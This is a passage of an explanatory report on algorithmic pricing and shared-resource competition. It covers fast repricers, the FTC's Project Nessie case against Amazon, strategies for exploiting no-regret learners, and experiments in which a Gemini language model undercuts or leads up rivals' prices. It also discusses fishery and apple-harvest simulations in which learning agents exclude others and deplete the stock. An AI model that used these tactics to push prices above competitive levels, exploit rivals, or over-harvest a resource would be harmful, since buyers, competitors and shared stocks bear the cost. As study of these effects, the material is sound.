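Either feature alone raises prices a little. With both, prices roughly double, and the fast firm keeps almost all of the gain. Its algorithm charges 1.93 if the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to the most profitable price against it. The slow firm would then earn at most about 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15. Its short-term interest therefore keeps it at 2.15, even though it has made no agreement and gains almost nothing. Because that price is above the collusive one, buyers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

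Commitment matters because the fast firm could also gain by undercutting. With its rival at 2.15, it could cut its own price to about 1.38 and earn about 1.44 until the slow firm reacted. An algorithm that nobody can quickly reprogram removes that option.

This assumes that the slow firm knows what the algorithm will do, so Brown and MacKay also tried a slow firm that knows nothing about its rival. It changes its price a little, checks whether its profit rose or fell, and keeps moving in the profitable direction. The fast firm charges a fixed percentage of the slow firm's price. When the fast firm responds instantly, the best percentage is about 92%, and the slow firm raises its price to 1.73, where it earns about 0.87 and the fast firm about 1.07. In one simulation with a moderate speed advantage, prices settled after about 20 periods.

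In that version the slow firm is the learner, and the rule influences the prices it learns to charge. An ordinary repricer can follow this rule, since "charge 8% less than this competitor" is a standard option. A firm that installs a learning system in a market with a fast legacy repricer may therefore see its prices rise, even though neither system was built to raise them.

The learner also needs less foresight when its rival responds faster. If Birch matched Dale's price within minutes instead of overnight, Dale would earn at the €120-a-day rate only for those minutes. It would in effect be choosing between €100 a day at a price of €30 and €70 a day at €25, and even a bandit algorithm that ignores the future would find the better price. If Birch's response is in force for a share $\alpha$ of the day, a cut to €25 earns $120 - 50\alpha$ on that day, so it no longer beats the €100 from staying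 at €30 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.4. Brown and MacKay find the same tendency in their own market, where both firms end up at the collusive price when the fast firm punishes by instantly matching prices.

With full commitment but an $\alpha$ below about 0.4, the fast firm earns less than the slow firm. Additional slow rivals weaken the effect, though with ten of them prices were still 18% above the competitive level. The model assumes that the fast firm knows demand well enough to calculate its rule. A badly tuned legacy repricer has the speed and the commitment, but its rule probably uses the wrong values, so the 61% gain in the example is best read as an upper bound on what such software would gain in that market.

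### The allegations about Project Nessie

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law cannot solve the problem of high prices that algorithms produce without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is trying a different approach in its case against Amazon, part of which concerns an algorithm known internally as Project Nessie.

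According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon began testing the Nessie algorithm in 2010 to see whether other online retailers tracked its prices (Insurance Journal, 2023). Nessie identified products for which Amazon predicted that other stores would follow a price increase. It raised those prices and kept them high when the other stores followed. If a competitor such as Target did not follow, the algorithm returned the product to its old price, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by TechSpot. The FTC puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion (Fortune, 2023).

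When both shops are stuck at €25, the strategy that suits Dale is to raise the price, accept a short loss, and keep the increase only if Birch follows. A failed attempt costs little if the seller can detect within hours whether its rivals have raised their prices too.

Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Its spokesman Tim Doyle told reporters that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. He told Courthouse News that it ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended, and ended several years ago. According to GeekWire, former employees described a problem of this kind to the Wall Street Journal. Target would hold a sale, Amazon and others would match it, and when the sale ended they would all stay at the low price because they were still matching one another. This is plausible in theory, because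 if two sellers each match the other's last price, any price they share will persist, including a very low one, until one of them departs from the rule and raises it.

The two accounts therefore describe much the same mechanism but differ on its purpose and effects. Amazon has also argued that the FTC contradicts itself. In the rest of the complaint, the FTC objects that Amazon matches low prices too often, while in the Nessie claim it objects that Amazon doesn't match them often enough, as JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC’s Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* reports.

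In September 2024, Judge John H. Chun allowed the Nessie claim to proceed under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, and under parallel state laws, according to the law firm BCLP. He found the allegations plausible but did not decide whether they are true. Chun is due to begin hearing the whole case, without a jury, on March 29, 2027. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides responded to the last major pretrial motions on November 25, 2026, that replies are due on December 23, and that the rulings will determine which claims reach trial. The trial date may move again because Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to keep it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

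### Telling leading from undercutting

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the learner was holding both sellers' prices up, although the seller with the undercutting rule was slightly cheaper once prices had settled. An observer who saw only the settled prices might conclude that the undercutting seller was competing hard and the learner had failed to adapt. The order of the price changes, and what each one cost, are better evidence of which seller is keeping prices high.

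| What to check | Undercutting | Leading prices upward |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's first move | A cut below the rival's price | A rise above the rival's price |
| Learner's profit just after the move | Rises | Falls until the rival follows |
| If the rival does not react | The learner keeps its new price | The learner reverses the rise |
| Products affected | Those where rivals react slowly or not at all | Those where rivals match prices |

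The second and third rows are the strongest evidence, because a seller has little reason to make an unprofitable move and then undo it unless it was waiting for someone to follow. Timing also helps. If Birch's repricer runs every night, its increases should come one night after Dale's, whereas a rise in the wholesale price of kettles would lead both shops to raise their prices in no regular order. Wholesale costs are still worth checking, because one shop may notice a cost increase before the other and raise its price first.

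The prices at which Nessie's increases began and ended would help distinguish Amazon's explanation from the FTC's. Amazon's explanation fits increases that began after it matched a sale and stopped near the pre-sale price. Increases on products that had not been discounted, or to well above the earlier price, would better fit the FTC's explanation.

An experimenter can test this more directly by replacing the rival's rule with a fixed price and letting the learner continue. If Birch's price is fixed at €30, a learner that had been staying at €30 only because Birch would match a cut should eventually move to €25. If it stays at €30, it may never have learned what a lower price would earn.

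## Predicting the outcome when rivals run a standard learning algorithm

Cedar's repricer learns from its own earnings, so unlike Birch's, it has no set response to a price cut. When each shop can charge only €30 or €25, Cedar earns at least €20 a day less at €30 than at €25, whatever Dale charges. Its program will therefore end up charging €25 almost every day, and Dale can earn no more than €70 on those days. Before then, Dale can earn €120 on any day when Cedar still charges €30. Dale's advantage depends on which price Cedar's program settles on and how long it takes to settle.

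### What Dale can secure in the long run

Theorists have mostly studied no-regret algorithms, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how to play against an opponent that uses one. They call the opponent "the learner" and the other player "the optimizer". Here, Cedar is the learner and Dale is the optimizer.

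Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most Dale could earn per round by committing to a policy, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting Cedar best-respond. They proved that Dale can get as close to this value as it likes against any no-regret opponent, as long as none of the opponent's actions is redundant. (An action is redundant if some mix of the others always does at least as well.)

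The quantity-setting market from earlier shows why. Suppose Dale produces 45 units every period, so Cedar's best output is 22.5. If Cedar produces $q$ in a given period, it earns $(q-22.5)^2$ less than it could have, and its regret is the sum of these losses. If average regret shrinks to zero, Cedar's output must settle at 22.5, and Dale's average profit approaches 1,012.50, compared with 900 in equilibrium. Dale doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm Cedar runs. In games where Cedar has two equally good replies, Dale can adjust its mix slightly so that the reply Dale prefers is strictly better for Cedar.

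Several such rivals are harder to lead than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two no-regret players fall into a repeating pattern. This pattern prevents the optimizer from securing the version of the Stackelberg value that assumes followers break ties against the leader. Dale therefore can't rely on the two-player guarantee in a market with Cedar and another standard learner.

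### How Dale can earn more than the Stackelberg value

Many popular no-regret algorithms, including the bandit algorithm Exp3, are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an action whose total reward so far is well below the best total. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed that Dale can sometimes exploit this in games like the one below. Dale chooses the row, Cedar chooses the column, and Dale's payoff is listed first.

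| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Dale's Stackelberg value is zero. If Dale plays Bottom more than half the time, Cedar's best response is Middle, and Dale loses 2 a round. Otherwise, no column gives Dale a positive average payoff.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and Cedar always picks the column with the highest total so far. Dale plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

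| Rounds | Dale plays | Cedar plays | Dale earns | Cedar's totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

Dale averages 0.9 a round, against a Stackelberg value of zero. Cedar should have played Middle during the last 450 rounds, but it didn't because Middle's total still included the heavy losses it would have made in the first half. Cedar earns nothing overall, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome, so Dale's extra profit does not reduce Cedar's. Cedar could have earned 450 by noticing that the game had changed.

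Ordinary regret doesn't register this mistake. No single column would have given Cedar more than zero over the whole 1,000 rounds, so its regret is zero. Swap regret does register it, because it asks how much Cedar would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If $\phi$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, and $g$ and $i(t)$ have the same meaning as in the regret formula given earlier, swap regret is

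$$\max_\phi \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( g_{\phi(i(t)),t} - g_{i(t),t} \right).$$

Replacing Right with Middle, and leaving Left alone, would have gained Cedar 450. Its swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 a round.

Against an opponent whose average swap regret shrinks to zero, Dale can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where such an opponent plays Right, Right must be very nearly its best response to Dale's average behavior in those rounds, or the opponent would have gained by swapping Right for another action. Dale's average payoff in those rounds therefore can't exceed what Dale would get by committing to that behavior, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to every other action the opponent plays.

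Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to impose this ceiling in a zero-sum game. It is also enough when the opponent has only two actions, because every swap amounts to playing one action more often. Outside those cases, the opponent needs low swap regret to guarantee the ceiling. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, a 2022 extension, proved that against any algorithm without low swap regret, an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value in some game by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The game may need many actions, so the proof does not show that a typical market offers such a gain.

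Exploiting a mean-based rival takes planning. A learner that maximizes only the current round's profit would not have played Top for 500 rounds while earning nothing. The rival's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals, so Dale can treat those totals as a state and steer them. Deng, Schneider and Sivan reduced the problem to finding the best path through a space with one dimension for each of the rival's actions, but left open how to compute that path.

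### Selling to a no-regret buyer

Braverman, Mao and colleagues had already found this weakness in an auction in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). A seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies at random. Suppose the value is €20 in half the rounds and €40 in the other half. With one fixed price, the seller earns at most €20 a round on average, either by charging €20 every time or by charging €40 and selling half the time. Against a mean-based buyer, a seller can collect almost the entire average value of €30.

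The seller does this by giving the item away to high bidders early and charging them very high prices near the end. The buyer's running totals for high bids still include the free items, so it keeps bidding high after high bids are no longer profitable. Braverman and colleagues also constructed a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than the posted price.

Their auction is unusual because it encourages the buyer to bid more than the item is worth to it. In common formats where overbidding never helps, the seller's best strategy is to charge winners their own bids and lower the minimum bid over time. This can bring in far more than a posted price, but also far less than the buyer's full value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, a 2023 follow-up, extended the full-extraction result to several mean-based buyers, but found that the results for common formats did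 not generalize in the obvious ways.

Some evidence suggests that real bidders resemble the buyer in this model. Braverman and colleagues cite work by Nekipelov and co-authors, who found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

### How long the long run is

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. For Exp3 with $K$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a suitable exploration rate, the standard guarantee is that expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most

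$$2\sqrt{(e-1)\,T K \ln K}.$$

With 21 possible prices, this guarantee allows average regret of about $21/\sqrt{T}$ of the largest possible profit after $T$ rounds. That is 47% after 2,000 rounds, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 4.4 million. These are worst cases, and Exp3 may do much better, but a firm can't count on the guarantee to protect it over a few thousand price changes.

### The pricing game and the two deployments

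Bichler and colleagues studied that shorter period in October 2026. In their main market, two firms sell the same product, and each unit costs them 0.10. Buyers want 1,000 units and will pay at most 0.36 for each. They all buy from the firm with the lower price, or half from each firm if the prices are equal. The standard learners choose among 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. A monopolist would charge 0.36 and earn a profit of 260 a period.

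If both firms charge $k$ steps above cost, each sells 500 units and earns $6.5k$. Undercutting by one step wins all 1,000 units and earns $13(k-1)$, which is more when $k$ is above 2. Charging the same price is therefore an equilibrium only at 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

The learner was Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model with no training for this game. Its weights stayed the same, and it learned by reading market data and keeping notes for its next decision. The team connected it to the market in two main ways.

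| | Point-price deployment (P-R-1) | Distribution deployment (D-S-25) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices |
| Frequency | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| Market data | A list of the last 100 periods, with the rival's prices | A summary of the last 75 periods, with only its own results |
| Instructions | Long-run profit is the "TOP PRIORITY" | Choose prices that perform well |

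The distribution deployment needs far fewer calls to the model, which matters for a shop selling low-value goods. The team chose its settings by having copies of it play each other, so they did not tune it against the rivals it later faced.

### Undercutting rivals that are still experimenting

The distribution deployment met four standard learners, in ten runs of 2,000 periods each:

- Exp3, which shifts probability toward prices that have paid
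- UCB, a bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to prices it has tried less often
- BM-RM, a bandit algorithm designed to minimize swap regret
- PPO, the deep reinforcement learning method that the JPMorgan market maker also used

The language model took 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit in every pairing. In the last 200 periods, it charged less than its rival 57% to 60% of the time and charged more 28% to 38% of the time. The table covers the same 200 periods, and its profit columns combine the paper's figures for total profit and profit shares.

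| Rival | Average selling price | Language model's share | Language model's profit, as % of monopoly profit | Rival's profit, as % of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.142 | 72% | 12% | 4% |
| BM-RM | 0.173 | 73% | 20% | 8% |
| PPO | 0.164 | 72% | 18% | 7% |
| UCB | 0.153 | 74% | 15% | 5% |

The rivals lost sales because they were still learning which prices sell, so they experimented with prices partly at random. If a rival chose among all 21 prices completely at random, a steady price of 0.23 would win half the demand and earn 25% of the monopoly profit, because the rival would often charge more.

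The team also wrote a short program that imitates the language model's choices. It mostly keeps its previous distribution, gives more weight to prices that were recently profitable, and tests only a few prices above the one it currently chooses most often. When the program replaced the language model in 70 simulated games, its final average price was within 0.020 of the model's, or about one and a half price steps. This suggests that undercutting these rivals takes no sophisticated reasoning, although the comparison covered prices, not profits. The program has no regret guarantee of its own. If a rival charges one price for a while and then raises it by a step, the program can end up charging one step too little indefinitely.

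A share of 71% to 72% measures the firm's lead over its rival, not its deviation gain. Calculating the deviation gain requires knowing what the same firm would have earned over 2,000 periods by running, for example, Exp3 against Exp3. The two programs would split the profit about equally, but total profit might be higher or lower, and the paper does not report it for these settings and this period. The result is therefore good evidence that the language model beats these rivals, but weaker evidence that installing it is worth the cost.

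### Why the result holds for a finite horizon

Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the advantage would be permanent. To find out where standard learning algorithms end up, they ran seven of them in all 28 possible pairings, including each against itself, for 10 million periods. Twenty-five pairings finished at equilibrium prices, which leave almost no profit. When neither algorithm used its rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, pairings took a median of about 640,000 periods to settle. Two copies of BM-RM took about 4 million.

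2,000 periods is very early compared with those times. For a shop that changes its price every hour, 2,000 periods is 12 weeks and 640,000 is 73 years, so an advantage that is temporary in theory could last longer than the software stays in use. The advantage showed little sign of fading during the experiment. The language model's lead averaged 27.7 per period over the full run and 24.9 over the last 200 periods.

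The two experiments also used different settings. In the 10-million-period runs, the bandit algorithms experimented less over time. In the contests with the language model, Exp3 spread a constant 30% of its choices evenly over all prices, and BM-RM did the same with 50%. Programs that kept those settings would never stop charging random prices, so a learner could go on profiting from them. To predict how long such an advantage will last, an observer needs to know whether the rival's experimenting fades.

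### Rivals that can evaluate every price

Standard learners can improve much faster if they see the rival's price. In this market, a firm that sees its rival charge 0.256 knows that 0.243 would have won every customer and earned 143, and that 0.269 would have sold nothing. From one period, it learns what each of the 21 prices would have earned, which is called full information. Pairs of full-information learners settled at equilibrium prices within 10,000 periods.

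The team tested the point-price deployment against such learners, two slower learners, and three simple rules. Each row below reports a single run, so differences between rows may partly reflect chance.

| Rival | Periods | Language model's share | Language model's profit, as % of monopoly profit | Rival's profit, as % of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 300 | 63% | 20% | 12% |
| PPO | 230 | 66% | 25% | 13% |
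| Coin betting (full information) | 300 | 29% | 16% | 38% |
| Weighted fictitious play (full information) | 100 | 46% | 10% | 11% |
| Regret matching (full information) | 300 | 75% | 12% | 4% |
| Raise price after a sale, lower it after none | 100 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| The same rule with random step sizes | 100 | 62% | 34% | 21% |
| Undercut the last price by one step | 86 | 84% | 58% | 11% |

Coin betting, a full-information algorithm with no learning rate to set, reversed the advantage and finished ahead of the language model. The language model kept returning to high prices, apparently to encourage its rival to follow, while coin betting stayed one or two price steps below. After about 200 periods the language model stopped doing this, and both prices fell. Weighted fictitious play, which best-responds to a forecast based mainly on the rival's recent prices, also finished slightly ahead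 of the language model.

The language model earned less against regret matching, where its share was 75%, than against coin betting, where its share was only 29%. Most of the 75% share came at prices of 0.112 to 0.126, where there was little profit to divide. Regret matching looks like an exception when judged by market share, but that measure can rank these contests in the wrong order for a firm that cares about its own profit.

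A second market, where products differ and a slightly higher price still attracts some customers, provides more runs. Bichler and colleagues scored prices on a scale from 0 (the equilibrium price) to 1 (the price that maximizes joint profit). Against full-information regret matching, the point-price deployment averaged 0.04 over five runs, so it had almost no high price to undercut. Against Exp3, it averaged 0.36 over three runs, while Exp3 averaged 0.46.

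The distribution deployment never faced a full-information learner, so its replicated 71% to 72% share holds only against rivals that learned from their own results.

### Simple rules and other language models

Two of the simple rules let the language model lead prices upward, as the analysis of rule-following rivals predicts. Against the rule that raises its price after a sale, the language model matched its rival's price from the third period. A tie counts as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both firms reached the 0.36 ceiling in period 21.

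Against the undercutting rule, the language model raised its price to the ceiling every five periods and then cut it ahead of the rule. A cycle of 0.360, 0.334, 0.308, 0.282 and 0.256 closely reproduces the reported profits. The rule always charges one step less than the language model's previous price, so the language model undercuts it by lowering its own price two steps. The rule has the lower price only in the period when the language model returns to the ceiling. The cycle gives the language model 60% of the monopoly profit and the rule 11%.

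When language models competed with each other, the selling price depended heavily on how they were deployed. Two point-price deployments averaged a price of 0.322 over five runs, leaving buyers 15% of the available surplus. Two distribution deployments of the same underlying model averaged 0.113 over ten runs, leaving buyers 95%.

The team traced much of this difference to the information given to the language model. In the market with differing products, deployments that asked the model for a single price scored 0.97 on the scale from equilibrium to joint-profit prices. The score fell to 0.56 when the rival's price was hidden, 0.53 when a summary replaced the list of past periods, and 0.31 with both changes. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price did not lower the score. Each figure is an average of five runs, and individual runs with only the rival's price hidden ranged from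 about 0.25 to 0.93.

The model's notes fit this pattern. In the point-price deployment, 94% of the notes mentioned the rival's likely reactions, price wars or similar matters, compared with 34% in the distribution deployment, where the notes were mostly about which of the model's own prices had sold. Such notes may not reflect how the model reached its decisions.

Mixed markets often produced a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest", in which one firm keeps returning to a high price and another charges slightly less and takes the customers. Each result below again comes from a **single run** of 300 periods, and the figures cover the last 100. Every agent made a decision every period. "Summary" means that the language model saw summarized data.

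| Agents | Average selling price | Who earned most |
|---|---|---|
| Point-price and summary with probabilities, prices visible | 0.356 | Summary agent, 66% |
| The same, rival's price hidden from the summary agent | 0.260 | Summary agent, 71% |
| Point-price and summary with one price, prices visible | 0.279 | Summary agent, 86% |
| The same, rival's price hidden from the summary agent | 0.254 | Point-price agent, 75% |
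| One point-price and two summary agents with probabilities, prices visible | 0.118 | Point-price agent, 89% |
| Three point-price agents | 0.260 | One agent, 42% |
| Four point-price agents | 0.360 | Equal shares |

The agent with more information often earned less. In the first two markets, the point-price agent held prices up while the other agent profited from undercutting it. The division of profit also varied with the model. When GPT-5.6 Terra replaced Gemini in the third market, the two agents split the profit equally at the ceiling. With the model's reasoning mode on, the point-price agent took 96% of the profit. One run of each is not enough to predict which agent will earn more.

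### Deep learners against a frozen Q-learner

An earlier study, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025), seems to show that newer learning methods beat older ones. The researchers trained two tabular Q-learners against each other for 1 million periods, then stopped one from learning and replaced the other with a new deep learner for 100,000 periods. The deep learner used either PPO or DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The researchers repeated each contest 20 times.

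In the market with an equilibrium price of 1.47 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of 1.92, the Q-learner kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while both deep learners settled near 1.60. At those prices, the market's demand formula gives the deep learner a profit of 0.34 to 0.36 and the Q-learner 0.22 to 0.24. Two Q-learners had averaged about 0.29 each, so replacing one of them with a deep learner raised that firm's profit by roughly 0.06 and cut its rival's by about as much. The best one-period reply to a price of 1.80 is 1.61, so the deep learner's price was very close to a best response.

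The Q-learner had stopped learning, so in the contest it was a rule-following rival rather than a standard learner and could not discover that its high price was no longer profitable. The design therefore can't show whether the deep learner won because it used a neural network or because it was the only one learning. Replacing the deep learner with a new tabular Q-learner would separate the two explanations. The authors say that the deep learners "quickly" outperformed the Q-learner. That is fair compared with the million periods of earlier training, but 100,000 hourly price changes would take more than 11 years.

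Another of their experiments gives better evidence about the effect of learning speed. Both Q-learners kept learning, but one moved its estimates further after each new result. The faster learner usually charged less and earned more, by a wide margin when its learning rate was 0.5 and its rival's was 0.01. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the difference was small. Both learners used the same method and kind of information, so the difference in learning rate explains the gap.

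### Speed, feedback and the form of regret

In a contest of a few thousand periods, how fast the rival learns matters most. BM-RM is the clearest example. The language model took as large a share from it as from the other algorithms, and earned more against it in the last 200 periods than against any of them, even though BM-RM minimizes swap regret and should therefore give an optimizer the least to exploit in the long run. BM-RM's heavy experimenting may explain some of this, but its guarantee partly depends on that experimenting. With 21 prices and 2,000 periods, the recommended rate of random choice under the theory behind the algorithm is 87.5%.

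Feedback matters mainly because it affects how quickly the rival learns. A program that can evaluate every price after each period needs far fewer periods to find a good one, and the only rivals that finished ahead of the language model had this ability. But that evidence comes from single runs with different algorithms. A better test would run the same algorithm against the same learner many times, with and without access to the learner's prices.

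The form of regret matters when the contest is long enough for the rival's guarantee to be meaningful and the learner can plan around the rival's memory. Neither condition held in these experiments. The distribution deployment profited from prices its rivals had not yet abandoned, and it showed no sign of preparing for 500 rounds to make a later gain.

If Dale can't inspect Cedar's software, it can estimate how fast Cedar adapts by holding a lower price and counting the days until Cedar's average price falls. The test costs Dale little if it would want to charge that lower price anyway. If Cedar responds within days, Dale should expect a short-lived gain and plan for the price that follows. If Cedar takes a year, most of Dale's profit will come from the period that the long-run theorems don't cover.

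## Measuring the effect on a shared resource

When the learner in the two-seller example expanded its output, the price fell, so buyers gained part of what the sellers lost. A resource that shrinks with use offers buyers no such gain. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* that each harvester in a fishery keeps the revenue from its own catch, but everyone bears the loss of stock. A learner can therefore gain while the total catch falls, leaving buyers with fewer fish.

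### One learner among four fishers

Suppose a fish stock $S$ grows by $0.5\,S\,(1 - S/100)$ a year. Here 0.5 is the growth rate and 100 is the capacity, the largest stock the water can support. Each fisher takes a set fraction of the stock per year, its harvest rate. If the rates add up to $h$, the stock settles where growth equals the catch, at

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{h}{0.5}\right).$$

Four fishers each harvest at a rate of 0.05. One then installs a learning system, and the other three keep their old rate. If the learner harvests at rate $x$, its long-run catch is $x \cdot 100\,(1 - (x + 0.15)/0.5)$, which is largest at $x = 0.175$.

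| | Total rate | Stock | Learner's catch | Each other fisher's catch | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 0.05 | 0.20 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Learner at 0.175, others at 0.05 | 0.325 | 35 | 6.125 | 1.75 | 11.375 |
| All four optimize, at 0.10 | 0.40 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Best joint rate, 0.0625 each | 0.25 | 50 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 12.5 |

The learner gains 3.125 a year, and the other three lose 3.75 between them. If they then install learning systems too, each recovers only 0.25. The first learner ends up with 2, which is less than it caught at the start, and the total catch is a third lower than it was then.

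The total catch can rise when one fisher learns. If all four had started at a rate of 0.02, the learner's best rate would be 0.22, and the total catch would rise from 6.72 to 12.32 because the fishery was underused. But each other fisher's catch would still fall from 1.68 to 0.88. An observer therefore has to measure the total and the others' catches separately.

The outcome also depends on what the other fishers hold fixed. In the table, they keep taking the same fraction of the stock, so they catch less as it shrinks. If each instead catches 3 a year whatever the stock, the three together take 9. The stock never grows by more than 12.5 a year, which leaves at most 3.5 for the learner. If the learner took 6.125, the total catch would exceed growth at every stock level, and the fish would run out.

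### The total catch can rise before it falls

The long-run figures don't show the transition. The stock is still 60 when the learner raises its rate, so fish remain plentiful for everyone for a while.

| Years after the change | Stock | Learner's catch per year | Each other fisher's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 37.7 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
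| 20 | 35.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 11.5 |

The total catch stays above the original 12 for almost 12 years, so someone who judged the new system by total catch would call it a success throughout that time. Measuring the stock would reveal the problem earlier. In the test fishery of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents receive a caution when the stock drops below 40% of capacity and a stronger warning below 20%. In the example, the caution would come after about seven years, when the total catch was still 13.

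Because of the delay, the outcome also depends on how heavily the learner weights future catches. A harvest rate of 0.175 maximizes the long-run catch, but a learner that maximized only this year's catch would take as much as it could. Harvesting at a rate of 0.35 or more would eventually drive the stock to zero.

### How simulated harvesters came to exclude one another

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of deep reinforcement learning in such a setting. Its agents moved around a grid and collected apples for reward. At each step, a collected apple had a 10% chance of regrowing if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1% chance if one or two did, and no chance if none did. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but firing brought no reward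 in itself.

A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups, in which every agent learned at once with DQN, went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
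3. From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that removing a competitor left more apples for themselves. They fired more and more often, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

At any moment, some of the agents were out of the game, so fewer were harvesting. This, rather than restraint, caused the recovery. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

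The researchers then let only one of twelve agents use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven mostly depleted the rest of the map. The agent with the beam earned more than the others, but because only it could use the beam, its lead is little evidence about the effect of learning itself. Wright's trader similarly profited from being able to choose between buying and selling.

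Another experiment more closely resembles the case of a learner whose rivals lag behind. All twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided some of the maps into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on a map with equally rich regions, but never did on a map where one region was richer. Where regions had several entrances or there were no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage. How long a lead lasts can therefore depend on whether the leader can keep others out of part of the resource, as well as on how fast the others learn.

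Perolat and colleagues also proposed several measures of a group's outcome, including efficiency, which is based on the total reward, and equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient. Neither is enough alone. In the fishery example, equality falls from 1 to 0.71 when one fisher learns, then returns to 1 when all four optimize, even though every fisher is then worse off than at the start.

### What later experiments changed

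The recovery in the third phase depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with DQN. With PPO, which is more widely used today, the agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under various settings. Caftory and colleagues conjecture that this is because PPO learns only from recent play, while DQN keeps replaying older experience. Once every agent is harvesting greedily, recent play contains no examples of a healthy stock. Giving PPO a store of old episodes could test this explanation.

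Changing the reward did stop PPO agents from depleting the resource. The method scores whole episodes by a group measure such as efficiency, trains a model to predict which of two episodes scored higher, and rewards each agent according to the model's prediction. In one version, the model learned to give a smaller reward for eating an apple with no others around it, which is the kind a group should leave. In another version, equality kept declining when the score counted only efficiency, but stopped declining when the score was efficiency multiplied by equality.

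This remedy needs someone with authority over every agent's reward. If four fishers accepted it and one kept its old reward, that one would be like the learner at 0.175. *Kant-Q* (2026) has the same limitation, because its agents learn a single action for all of them to take. In the fishery example, the best shared rate is 0.0625, but a lone fisher who adopted it while the others harvested at 0.10 would catch 1.72, and each of the others would catch 2.75. In a simulated lake, the *Kant-Q* agents each caught 120 tons over 12 months without exhausting the fish. Other agents in the same tests averaged 113 tons, only 6% less, but with an equality score of 0.70.

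Danassis and colleagues change prices rather than the harvesters' objectives. A learning policymaker sets the price of fish while all the harvesters learn, and where fish are scarce, its prices preserve the stock much better than market equilibrium prices do. A government could impose such prices through taxes or subsidies, and they would also apply to a newcomer.

### How senders share an internet link

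Internet traffic is a real case of a newer program entering a network of older ones. When many senders share a link and packets arrive faster than it can carry them, the excess packets wait in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, the router discards packets. Each sender sets its own rate using a congestion control algorithm, which infers a suitable rate from delays and lost packets.

The most common algorithm is CUBIC. It puts more and more data on the link until a packet is lost, then cuts the amount by 30% and starts growing again. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates how fast the link can deliver its data and how long a round trip takes when there is no queue. Multiplying the two gives the amount of data that would just fill the link, and BBR keeps at most twice that amount in transit. The original version mostly ignores lost packets.

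BBR follows fixed rules that engineers designed for reacting to the link, rather than learning its own. Its history can show what happens when a new policy competes with older ones, but not what policy a learning system would discover.

*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) cites a late-2019 estimate that BBR already accounted for more than 40% of downstream traffic. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify adopted it, and higher throughput was the reason companies most often gave for switching.

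### Why models predict a mixture of BBR and CUBIC

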